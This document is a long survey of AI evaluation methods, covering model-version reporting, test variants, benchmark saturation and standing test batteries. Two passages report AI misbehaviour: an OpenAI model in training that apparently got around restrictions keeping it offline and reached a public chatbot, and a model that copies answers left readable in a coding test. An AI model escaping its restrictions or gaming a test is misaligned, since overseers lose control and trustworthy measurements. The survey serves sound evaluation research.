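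*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this has already happened with public tests of hacking ability. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered these tests useless. In July 2026, US agencies had less than a month left to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models.

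When a test can no longer rule out a danger, a developer can look for a harder test or take precautions as if the danger were real. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. A developer that takes precautions doesn't have to wait for a decisive test, but it may restrict a harmless model.

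Even testing before release can come too late. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI research model, still in training, got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. For risks like this, developers have to test and monitor a model while building it.

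### What a paper should state about its model

Readers of published studies need to know which model the results describe. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items in four groups.

| Question | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Which model did the researchers test? | The exact version; the provider and means of access; the dates of the test |
| How does it compare with others? | Its place in the developer's range and why they chose it; whether the claim concerns the best models, models in common use or one class of model; what they compared it with |
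| How did they run it? | Whether reasoning was on; how much reasoning they allowed; tools and search; any surrounding software; the prompts |
| What do the results support? | Settings for choosing answers and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Under one proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it omitted the exact version tested, the kind of model that its claim covers or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Stating all three takes about two sentences. A paper might say, for example, that the researchers tested a named version of GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning mode, and that the results concern cheap models in common use. Nobody could then reasonably cite it as evidence about the best models. The study could still be useful to a clinic that uses a cheap model and needs to know how well it works.

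The three facts strangely omit the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess this date for most of the papers in their audit, and their main result changed greatly depending on the guess. The detailed specification for VERSIO-AI requires the date and the version but not the other two facts. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Requiring all four facts would add only a few words.

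Researchers also seem more likely to omit the date than the version. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 papers on language models in leading medical journals, which found that 96.9 per cent gave the version but only 50.9 per cent gave the date of use. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found much poorer reporting in trials, only half of which gave a version, an access date or similar details. But they searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the others may have given these details in the full text.

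Companies sometimes make the exact version impossible to report. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots through their ordinary websites, which showed names such as "GPT-5.5 Instant" but not the precise version. The researchers reported the names they could see and decided in advance to include only models released before 1 July 2026. This would satisfy VERSIO-AI, which calls for the most exact name the provider reveals. But later readers could not tell whether a company had changed a model without renaming it.

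Some papers already limit their conclusions as Gringras and Salahshoor recommend. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. The researchers state that their findings apply only to the prompts, settings, websites and period they tested.

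A checklist cannot make an old result apply to a new model, and it does not give researchers access to better models. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also want research funders to pay for that access. They have built an online tool, FRONTIERLAG, which estimates how far the model in a given paper was behind the best one available. Readers can use it for papers already in print, although its estimates are less certain when a paper does not give the dates of its tests.

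### Trials in which the model can be replaced

*Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (McCullum, Agassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had already discontinued 54 per cent of the models that medical studies had compared with human experts. One such study, published on 1 October 2024, tested o1-preview, which OpenAI replaced on 17 December. McCullum and colleagues want fewer studies comparing models with doctors and more research whose conclusions do not depend on one version of a model.

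The Oxford study produced some conclusions of this kind. Its evidence that exam questions and simulated patients are poor substitutes for human participants concerns testing methods, and it came from three quite different models. The results could still be different with a newer model, for example if it asks such good questions that it no longer matters what people leave out at first. But researchers would need to test it with people to find out.

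Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced, and say a team could commit to using the newest model available when it registers its plan, then adapt from there. They do not set out a full design, but one could work as follows. A group of clinics wants to know whether a chatbot helps patients decide when to seek urgent care. Researchers randomly give half the patients access to the chatbot, while the other half seek help as usual. Every six months, the researchers replace the model under rules written in advance, and they record which version each patient used. After two years, they can estimate the effect of offering a chatbot that the clinics keep up to date. That estimate is more relevant to the clinics' decision than the effect of a model that no longer exists.

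The clinics would have less precise results for each version. With 600 answers and a success rate of 35 per cent, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. If the researchers divide those answers equally among four versions, the margin for each is about eight points. An average over all four could also hide one version that did harm. The researchers would have to keep a comparison group throughout, because an improvement between two periods might come from a change in the patients rather than the model.

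The rules for replacing the model matter as much as the schedule. Clinics should not assume the newest version is the safest, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of OpenAI's safety evaluations. Each replacement would need to pass a short set of safety tests before any patient used it. If it failed, the researchers would need the right to keep the old model or stop the trial.

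## Reporting results over many variants of a test

Kosinski's first scores showed only that GPT-3.5 usually passed stories of the familiar kind. Ullman's eight altered stories showed that it could fail when the pattern changed, but not how often. Researchers can find out how often a model fails, and after which changes, by testing every item in many variants and publishing all the results instead of one score.

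### Writing and checking the variants

The procedure has six steps:

1. State the ability under test and what it does not include.
2. List changes that should leave the answer the same and changes that should alter it.
3. Write several variants of every item, using both lists.
4. Ask people to check the variants and try to answer them.
5. Run every variant on the model with the same settings.
6. Report the results for each kind of change as well as the average.

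Suppose the ability is solving one-step word problems with numbers below 100. In one item, a shop has 24 apples and sells 9, and the model has to work out how many are left. Changing the apples to pears or adding a typing error should make no difference to the answer. If the shop sells 11 apples, the answer changes from 15 to 13, and if it buys 9 instead of selling them, the answer is 33. A model that has memorized "15" or always subtracts when a problem mentions a shop would fail at least one of these last two variants.

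*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that look like the originals but have different solutions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution.

Researchers can also grade the changes by severity. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts them into families, such as rewording, spelling mistakes and unnecessary text. Each family has several levels and a stated expected result, such as the same answer. A tester can then report the level at which a model starts to fail.

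Grading can also separate models that score about the same on the original test. Bradley (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, scrambled characters in passages that models had to answer questions about. Several leading models scored similarly on the clean text, but their scores spread out when each character had a 30 per cent chance of being scrambled. People would also struggle with such text, so a low score shows a lack of robustness only if people do better on the same passages.

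People need to check that each variant has the expected answer. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rephrase task instructions and checked the new wordings by hand. About 90 per cent were correct for one benchmark and 84 per cent for another. Removing the faulty ones hardly changed the ranking of the models, but faulty variants matter more when a model has to pass every variant of an item. If one variant in ten is faulty, about 57 per cent of items with eight variants will include at least one faulty variant (1 − 0.9⁸).

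A variant can have the right answer and still be harder than the original, which is why people should also try to solve it.

### Four figures to report

Suppose a test has 100 items, and each appears in four variants: the original, one with new names, one with new numbers and one with typos. The mean score is the average over all 400 answers. The worst variant is the one with the lowest score, and the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The fourth figure is the share of items the model gets right in every variant.

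| Invented model | Mean | Worst variant | Spread | Right in all four forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misses the same ten items in every form | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| B misses a different ten items in each form | 90% | 90% | 0 | 60% |
| C misses 40 items with new numbers and nothing else | 90% | 60% | 40 points | 60% |

The mean hides the differences between these models. A cannot do certain problems, B is unreliable across the whole test, and C has trouble with new numbers.

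The mean also depends on which variants the researcher includes. If a model scores 95 per cent on eight variants and 20 per cent on two, its mean is 80. Adding ten rewordings as easy as the first eight would raise the mean to 87.5, although the model has not changed. A report should therefore give a separate score for each type of change to the test.

The gap between a model's best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of variants, even when the scores differ only by chance. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right, whatever the wording, its best and worst scores on ten versions of a 100-question test will typically be about 12 points apart.

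Chance also produces what *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) calls "flips", where a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. If a model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, 9 per cent of pairs will be flips even if the change has no effect. Another 9 per cent will go from wrong to right, so a report should count changes in both directions.

### How often a model passes every variant

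If a model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of eight variants of an item, and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right on about 43 per cent of items (0.9⁸). But errors are often correlated, because a model that cannot do a problem will probably fail most versions of it. The next table shows how much this correlation matters for a model with a mean score of 90 per cent.

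| How the errors fall | Items right in all eight variants |
|---|---|
| Each variant trips the model on a different tenth of the items | 20% |
| Every error is independent | 43% |
| The model is right 99% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 54% on the rest | 74% |
| The model always fails the same tenth of the items | 90% |

In practice, a model's errors across variants of a question can be strongly correlated. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 school science questions, each asked with 12 prompt templates. Gemma-2 scored about 90 per cent on the full benchmark. On 43 of the 50 questions, its answers were either all right or all wrong. If its errors were independent, one would expect only about 14 such questions. If Gemma-2 was also right about 90 per cent of the time on this sample, it answered between 77 and 86 per cent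 of the questions correctly with all 12 templates.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turn this idea into a single number. They divide the variation in a model's results into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *V*<sub>item</sub> comes from differences in difficulty between items, and *V*<sub>prompt</sub> from the model getting the same item right in one variant and wrong in another. The share due to the prompt is zero for a model that fails the same items in every variant, and 100 per cent for one that is equally likely to fail any item in any variant.

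Some of the variation attributed to the prompt may be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they treat the prompt's share as an upper limit. Testers can separate chance from the prompt's effect by running every variant several times.

### Why variants do not count as separate questions

Testing 100 problems in 50 variants each produces 5,000 answers but less information than 5,000 different problems would. If a model scores 80 per cent and the answers are independent, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points. If the model always gets either all 50 variants of a problem right or all 50 wrong, there are only 100 independent results, and the margin is about 7.8 points.

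Most cases fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating related questions as a cluster and calculating the standard error as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}d_1d_2}$$

where *SE* is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of answers, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are how far the scores on two variants lie above or below the mean. The sum takes each pair of variants in the same cluster once. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above the mean or both are below it, so the error bar widens when a model tends to pass or fail the variants of an item together.

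The correction can be large. One benchmark Miller examined has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, making 2,500 questions. Its standard error was 0.86 points calculated the ordinary way and 1.62 points with clustering. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

Adding variants therefore helps show how robust a model is on the chosen problems, but only more problems can show much about its performance on others. When comparing two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. If the models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this makes the margin of error about 29 per cent smaller than treating the scores as unrelated would. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations from a table of per-item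 results.

### Changing the format and the wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitalization, spacing, punctuation and option numbering in prompts while keeping the words and questions the same. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median spread in accuracy over ten random formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

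The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was about a 14 per cent chance that the other led by at least two points in a second format. No format was best for every model, so giving all models the same prompt did not guarantee a fair comparison.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and varied the wording of the instructions, with an average of 240 checked wordings per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two words was longer. Its accuracy was 4 per cent with one wording and 70 per cent with the same wording plus quotation marks around the words. In another task, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised one model's accuracy by 46 points on average and lowered a related model's by 28.

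They recommend choosing the figure that suits the reader. A company that will use one fixed instruction needs the best score a model can reach, while someone whose users write their own prompts needs the average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B both reached 74 per cent with their best instruction, the highest of any model in the main study, but averaged only 17 and 15 per cent across all instructions.

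These models are now old, and part of their apparent sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Automatic scoring of multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities a model gives to the options and ignores the answer the model would write. Hua and colleagues found that, with this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the 12 templates. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Sclar and colleagues also ranked options by probability in their main results, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks.

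Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity to prompts. On a set of very difficult science questions, human markers gave Gemma-2's answers the same verdict across all 12 prompt templates for only 52 per cent of the questions. An average score can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change with the prompt.

In a more recent comparison, revised in October 2026, Romanou and colleagues applied changes such as typing errors, added spaces and rewording to widely used benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

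| Model | Errors and spacing in words | Characters added around the prompt | Extra context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models lost little when the changes only added characters around the prompt, but typing errors and spacing affected them about as much as they did the open models. Some of each loss is probably due to chance, because the table reports the worst of several results. The GPT-5 figures are weak evidence of how it would do with its reasoning fully on. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, but its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

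A language model and human experts checked samples of these variants and judged that 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. But it is easier to judge that a question full of typing errors still makes sense than to answer it, so this check does not show how much the changes would lower people's scores.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 problems each, and tested 25 models on them. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and others with an added statement that should not affect the answer.

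| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

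They took the variation between the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* replies that any model that sometimes makes mistakes should show such variation. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If it had an independent 79.1 per cent chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would have been 4.1 points, so its scores varied less than expected from chance alone.

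The fall in the average score is better evidence, since 22 of the 25 models scored lower with the new names and numbers. But the new numbers also tended to be larger. One original problem involved 62 toys, while its template used totals between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 per cent with numbers closer to the original. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

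Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models and treated all versions of a problem as a cluster. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and four of those no longer did after the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers.

They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models had struggled. Phi-2's difficulty disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had been making arithmetic errors. Gemma-2B did better when the examples listed the known quantities first, so it may have been mixing up what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

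With only 100 problems, this analysis could miss a drop of a few points, so a result that is not significant does not prove that a model was unaffected. Nearly all the models did worse, which is some evidence of a real effect, though larger numbers in the problems would also have lowered all their scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but doubt that extensive statistical testing would add much to their main argument.

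The irrelevant statements caused much larger drops, which neither chance nor larger numbers can easily explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) reran the test and examined whether the statements were really irrelevant. Apple had not released the original set, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. With these statements added, the models showed almost the same drop as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them clearly irrelevant. One that it rejected added an item's price from the month before. On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

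This is good evidence that ambiguous statements caused much of the drop in the rerun, but weaker evidence about the original test. The kiwi problem is hard to call ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis, although according to the rerun a model may reasonably assume that a detail is there for a reason. The check also used models instead of people as judges, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36 per cent of the statements while GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent. Strict filtering may have removed the most misleading statements along with the unfair ones.

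MGSM-Pro, as summarised on researcher Kosei Uemura's profile page at Mila, gives five versions of each problem in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many languages with little available training text. A model that is robust to such changes in English may therefore not be robust to them in other languages.

### When a variant tests something else

A model may fail a variant because it lacks an ability other than the one being tested, as the SCALPEL study found with the transparent bag. Researchers can check for this with a control. For example, if a model fails the apple problem with larger numbers, they can give it the same arithmetic without the story. If it fails that too, the problem is probably its arithmetic rather than its understanding of the story. Researchers can also separate the two by letting the model use a calculator.

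People also make mistakes when the numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that changing the names in a problem would make less difference to the scores of a schoolchild who understood mathematics than it did to the models' scores, but they reported no scores from children. A fair comparison would give people the same variants and compare how far the scores drop. If people fall from 95 to 90 per cent and a model falls from 95 to 70, the variant is probably a little harder for everyone, and the model's other 20 points need a different explanation.

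People's results also give a realistic standard for how often a model should pass every variant of an item. If careful adults pass all eight variants on 80 per cent of items, it would be unreasonable to require a model to do so on 100 per cent before crediting it with the ability.

### Holding back whole families

Developers can train on variants once researchers publish them, which is why Ullman did not release a generator. Keeping some of the numbers secret gives little protection, because a model trained on thousands of versions of a problem about apples will probably do well on the same problem with new numbers.

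Researchers can instead publish some families of changes and keep others secret. For false-belief stories, they might publish the variants with transparent containers and telephone calls but hold back all those in which a character misremembers something. If a model then improved only on the published families, that would suggest its developer trained on them.

This comparison works only if the secret families are about as hard as the published ones. Researchers can check this by testing models that came out before the published families did. Suppose an old model scores 60 per cent on both sets, while a new one scores 90 per cent on the published set and 65 per cent on the secret set. A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the new model's 25-point gap, because the old model did equally well on both.

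An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues suggests that training on one family does not always help with another. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 mathematics problems with one extra condition, made from templates that were not in the test. The model became slightly better at other problems with one extra condition, but worse at those with two. The experiment used only one small model. Training can help more when the families are more alike, so the secret families need to differ in more than their names and numbers.

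When variants are secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and a company may still see them when researchers send them to a model on its servers. Researchers can ask independent reviewers to check each family of secret variants, then publish the family after use and replace it with a new one.

### Keeping the cost down

A test with 1,000 items, eight variants and 20 prompt formats needs 160,000 answers from each model. Mizrahi and colleagues tested only a few OpenAI models on a small scale, partly because running everything on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars.

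The average takes the least computation to estimate. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen wording and repeated the test 20 times. A single run of this kind takes no more computation than an ordinary test and gives an unbiased estimate of the average over all the wordings. But it cannot show which items the model would pass in every variant, because it tests each item in only one.

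To estimate the spread, Sclar and colleagues started by testing many formats on a few questions each. Their program, FormatSpread, uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, giving more questions to the formats that seem most likely to be the best or worst. It tested 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for an average of less than $10 per task.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates the whole distribution of scores across prompts. Its method tests each prompt on only some of the questions, then uses patterns in the answers to predict the missing ones. With 100 prompt templates, this took about as much computation as running the full test with two templates.

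A small sample of templates is sometimes enough. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more than 100 on the science questions. But a small sample may miss rare failures. If a model fails with one template in 50, a random sample of 12 has about a 22 per cent chance of including one that causes the failure (1 − 0.98¹²).

### Using the report when the next model arrives

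Suppose a report on an old model gives a mean score of 88 per cent, a score of 45 per cent on problems with irrelevant statements, and a spread of eight points across prompt formats. A new model then scores 91 per cent on the original test in a single format. The three-point gain could easily come from the choice of format, and it does not show whether irrelevant statements still mislead the new model.

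The old report tells researchers which families to test first, and they can run the same variants on the new model and compare the two models item by item. If the score with irrelevant statements rises from 45 to 85 per cent, the old weakness has mostly gone, but if it rises only to 48, the new model has nearly the same weakness despite its better headline score. Readers can also see from the old report that a single surprising failure on one wording would not have been unusual for the old model.

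If a paper publishes every answer, with the exact prompt and model version, a later researcher who finds a faulty variant can remove it and recalculate the results, even if the old model is no longer available. With only an average, the researcher would have to discard the whole result or accept it with the fault included.

A model that passes every family of variants may still fail on a change that nobody thought to include, and the results cannot show whether it reaches its answers the way people do. A low score may also come from weak elicitation. If the model needs a tool or more time to reason, adding more rewordings will not fix the problem.

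## Standing sets of tests that are rerun on every model

Several teams have tried Ullman's changes on later models, but they wrote their own stories and scored them differently, so nobody can say exactly how much the models improved. A standing battery is a set of tests, with variants, that a team maintains and reruns in the same way on every new model, so readers can compare each result with the earlier ones.

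Evaluators have to rerun these tests often. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. A team that tested models once a year would miss several leading models.

### What a battery contains

Suppose a team wants to track how well models handle false beliefs. Its battery could have these parts:

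| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 100 anchor stories, which stay secret and appear in every edition | Comparing results from different editions |
| 200 new stories in each edition, published with the results | Letting outsiders check the test |
| 100 new stories in each edition, secret until the edition ends | Detecting models that have trained on the published stories |
| Four variants of every story, including some in which the character is right | Measuring robustness |
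| Answers from adults to every story | Finding unclear stories and showing what score to expect from people |

The anchors need to resemble the rest of the battery. If they were all stories about transparent containers, a model that had improved only on those stories would seem to have improved on every kind. For the reasons Bowman gave, the team should also avoid choosing anchors because a particular model failed them.

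People have to answer the new stories in every edition, because a model's score of 80 per cent means little unless we know whether careful adults score 82 or 99 per cent.

### What has to stay the same between runs

The team has to use the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule each time, because different settings can change a model's score. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times, it averaged 55 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but it can't be sure which ones, because developers often don't report them. Someone who took an old model's score from one source and a new model's from the other could mistake this ten-point gap for progress.

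Changes to the scoring can have the same effect. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle games made two changes in April 2026. They switched the human baseline for each level from the second-best human to the median human, and they raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15 times the baseline. Either change can raise a model's score even if it plays no differently. The changes may well be improvements, but the organisers would have to rescore the older models before anyone could compare them with new ones.

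A scoring rule can also stop measuring the same thing even if nobody changes it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly have to think about loopholes in their tasks as models become better at solving problems. For example, if a coding test leaves the answers in a folder that the model can open, a newer model might find and copy them even though an older model never looked there. The newer model's higher score would then be no evidence that it codes better, so someone has to read a sample of the successful attempts after every run.

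If the setup stays fixed, prompts and settings that suited old models may lower the scores of new ones. A uniform setup was not equally fair to all older models either. In Epoch AI's tests, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15 per cent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the rules gave no credit for answers in the wrong format.

The team can deal with this by testing each model twice, once with the standard setup and once with the best setup it can find. Suppose an old model scores 60 per cent with the standard setup and 62 with the best one, and a new model scores 70 and 85. The gain is 10 points with the standard setup and 23 with the best ones. The first figure is easier to compare across years, but the second better reflects the change in what the models can do, provided the testers put equal effort into finding the best setup for each model.

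### Placing two editions on one scale

When a team replaces questions, the new ones may be easier or harder than the old ones. If model A was tested on the first edition of the false-belief battery and model B on the second, a difference in their scores may be due to the questions rather than the models.

| Model | 100 anchor stories | 300 stories written for that edition |
|---|---|---|
| A, first edition | 60% | 70% |
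| B, second edition | 80% | 65% |

B scored slightly lower than A on the stories written for each edition, but much higher on the anchors, which were the same for both models. The second edition's new stories are therefore probably harder.

The formula behind the ECI can show how much harder. If every slope is 1, the gap between a model's ability *C* and a set's difficulty *D* depends only on its score *s*:

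$$C-D=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

We can set the anchors' difficulty at 0. A's score of 60 per cent on them gives it an ability of 0.41, and B's score of 80 per cent gives it 1.39. A's 70 per cent on the first edition's stories corresponds to a gap of 0.85, so those stories have a difficulty of 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44. B's 65 per cent on the second edition's stories corresponds to a gap of 0.62, so their difficulty is 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77.

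From these figures, the team can estimate that B would have scored about 86 per cent on the first edition's stories, where A scored 70, and that A would have scored about 41 per cent on the second edition's, where B scored 65. B is clearly the better model, although its published score was lower.

The estimates are rough because, with only 100 anchors, A's score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points. A real team would use more anchors and combine the results of many models.

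The method also fails if B was trained on some of the anchors. Suppose it would otherwise have scored only 70 per cent on them. Using that score, the same calculation gives the second edition's stories a difficulty of 0.23 instead of 0.77, and A's predicted score on them becomes 54 per cent instead of 41. If A is still available, the team can run it on the new stories and see which prediction is closer.

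Anchors become less useful over time even if they stay secret. Once most models get 98 or 99 of the 100 right, the anchors barely distinguish between them, and the team has to replace some. It can do this gradually, so that the second edition shares anchors with the first and the third shares others with the second. But each link between editions adds a small error, and these errors accumulate. If they are independent and each is 0.1 on this scale, the error after nine links is about 0.3, nearly a third of the gap between A and B.

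Evaluators can also link two editions of a test by running the same models on both. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to check a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions. After two updates, the models that had been run on every edition scored about 1.2 per cent lower on average than on the original questions. Their ranking barely changed, with a correlation above 0.997 from each edition to the next. However, much of this agreement came from shared questions, because the second update replaced only 132 of the 1,000. The correlation does not show how well two editions with no questions in common would agree.

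Epoch AI uses models to link editions of a test on a larger scale. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, are listed as separate benchmarks so that the index can estimate the difficulty of each.

Scores on two versions of an index can be compared directly only if enough data links their benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, too little data links the private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's version of the index can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

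### When tests stop separating the best models

A battery becomes less useful when the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is among 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. Their saturation index is

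$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and *n* is the number of questions. *R* compares the gap between the two models with the uncertainty in their scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large.

MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems. The best model in the data, OpenAI's o3, scored 99.2 per cent, and the fifth-best scored 98.2 per cent, a gap of 0.010 as a proportion. The standard error *SE* is 0.034, so *R* is 0.010/0.034, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92. The top five models' scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* spanned 11.4 points, and the index is 0.22.

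Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation. Fourteen of these were at 0.9 or above.

These counts depend on an unusual formula, in which the standard error is divided by the square root of *n* instead of *n*, treating 500 questions as if there were only about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the ordinary standard error, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14 instead of 0.92, although a standard test would still find no significant difference between the first and fifth models. When the researchers applied the ordinary version to all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ordinary standard error is smaller, which lowers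 the index, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably have counted as saturated under it.

The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If five models all scored 30 per cent, it would be 1. On LiveBench, for example, the top five models scored about 79 per cent, within 1.09 points of one another, which gives an index of 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model might still score higher.

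*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) defines saturation differently, counting a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the tested models score above 80 per cent. On SNIPS, which tests whether a model can recognise what a user wants, 32 of 41 models did. The paper recommends keeping SNIPS mainly for comparison with older results. This definition of saturation is simple, but testing enough additional weak models would make any benchmark unsaturated.

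#### Age, expert writers and secrecy

Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5 per cent were saturated, compared with 42.9 per cent of those released in the previous two years, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. In a model that included many properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. But the number of questions is part of the index, so some of its apparent effect comes from the formula.

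Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, for example, still distinguished between the best models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues caution that age and authorship are hard to separate, because the benchmarks written by paid online workers were generally older. Experts may also write harder questions, which models take longer to master.

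Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The study therefore gives no good reason to stop keeping questions secret. Secrecy can still stop a model from memorising the answers, even though it can't stop several developers from building models that are about equally good.

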